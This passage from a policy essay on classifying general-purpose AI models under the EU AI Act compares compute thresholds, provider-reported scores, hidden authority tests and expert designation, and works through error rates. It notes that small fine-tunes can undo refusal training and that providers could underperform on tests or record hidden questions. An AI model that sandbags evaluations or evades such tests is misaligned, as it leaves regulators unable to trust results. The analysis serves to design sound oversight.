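Another company modifying Llama 3.1 405B would need about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of what Meta used, to create a new model in the legal sense. That is more than the Act's threshold for systemic risk and, by the usual rule of thumb, enough to train the model on about 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens, which might be enough to undo much of the refusal training, takes less than a millionth of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its condition.

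A company can apply the compute rule before it starts work, whereas measuring behaviour requires a finished model and a large set of tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest connecting the two approaches by modifying a range of models by different amounts and measuring how far their ability profiles move. If compute or data reliably predicted the change, the regulator could use that evidence to set a limit on compute or data that is easy to apply. It would need a separate limit for each common method of modification, because some kinds of fine-tuning change a model much more than others for the same compute.

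### Four ways to run the threshold

The regulator also has to decide who does the testing and whose result counts. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Legal certainty | Cost | Gaming | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute as a filter, then tests | High for the filter, lower for the tests | Moderate, since only models above the filter need tests | Compute is hard to fake, but a distilled model can stay below the filter | Filter result before training, test results after it |
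| Published score that providers calculate | High once the model exists | Low, and mostly for providers | Easiest to game | Days after training |
| Hidden tests run by the authority | Low, because providers can't check the result in advance | High for the authority | Hardest to game, if the questions stay secret | Weeks or months |
| Designation by expert judgement | Lowest | Moderate, mostly experts' time | No score to aim for, but more room for lobbying | Possibly fast in an emergency, otherwise slow |

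A compute filter saves the most work, but at the current threshold it would exclude strong models trained with little compute, such as DeepSeek-V3. The regulator could lower the filter to 10^24 FLOP if the only immediate requirement for models above it were a set of cheap tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues set a rough limit of $1,000 per benchmark, so all six benchmarks in their basket would cost a provider up to $6,000, plus staff time.

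A score that providers calculate themselves is the easiest to understand and manipulate. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that reputation limits deliberate underperformance, because customers will see a low score as a sign of a weak model. This limit works best if providers have to publish the scores they report to the regulator. Otherwise a company could advertise one score and report a lower one from a less favourable set-up.

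Hidden tests would help with that, but the authority needs access to the model and has to keep the questions secret. The Commission can now demand access, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If the authority sends its questions to a model on the provider's servers, the provider may be able to record them. The authority would then have to use each question only once, or run the model on machines that the provider can't monitor.

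The AI Office also needs more people. The Commission has proposed 38 extra posts, according to Soares, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The office is also getting outside help. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory will develop tools for evaluating cyber risks and assess models on demand. Consulting firms may have AI companies as clients, so their independence matters. The AI Office has held a workshop on this subject, which the European Commission describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

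So far the AI Office has mostly asked for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some about safety, security and outside evaluations. If the answers aren't sufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself. These powers are for checking whether providers meet their duties, but the Office could use the same staff and tools to classify models.

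Expert judgement is the most flexible of the four, because experts can respond to a danger that no benchmark measures. It is also the hardest to predict, because a provider can't work out in advance how the 60 experts on the EU's scientific panel will vote. It therefore suits unusual cases better than routine ones. The panel is still new, and first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

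### Who bears the errors

All four designs will put some models on the wrong side of the line. Suppose 10 of 40 models belong above it, and a test is right 90% of the time in each group. On average, the test will identify 9 of the 10 and miss 1. It will also wrongly include 3 of the other 30, so a quarter of the 12 models with extra duties shouldn't have them.

The providers of the 3 wrongly included models have to pay for evaluations and security that the law didn't intend for them, and they may pass some of that cost on to their customers. The public bears most of the risk from the missed model, because nobody has to look for its dangers or report incidents. Competitors are also at a disadvantage, because they pay to meet duties that an equally capable rival avoids.

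A second test can reduce one kind of error, but it increases the other. The table assumes that the second test is also right 90% of the time and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first.

| Procedure | Models missed | Models wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 1 | 3 |
| Second test for the 12 models above the line, which must pass both | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Second test for the 28 models below the line, which need to pass only one | 0.1 | 5.7 |

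Allowing only providers above the line to appeal has the effect shown in the second row. It removes nearly all the false alarms but almost doubles the number of missed models. A compute filter followed by tests has a similar effect, because a model has to exceed both thresholds to be included. A regulator that cares more about missed models would also have to retest some models below the line, as in the third row. It could start with models that are close to the line or have scores that look suspiciously low.

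When fewer models belong above the threshold, false alarms make up a larger share of the models the test places there. If the regulator raised the threshold until only 4 of the 40 models belonged above it, the same test would on average correctly identify 3.6 of them and wrongly include 3.6 of the other 36. Half of the regulated models would then be regulated by mistake, even though the test was as accurate as before.

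In practice, two tests will often have related errors. For example, DeepSeek-R1 would probably have failed again on a second test with the same token limit. A retest is therefore much more informative if it changes the set-up as well as the questions.
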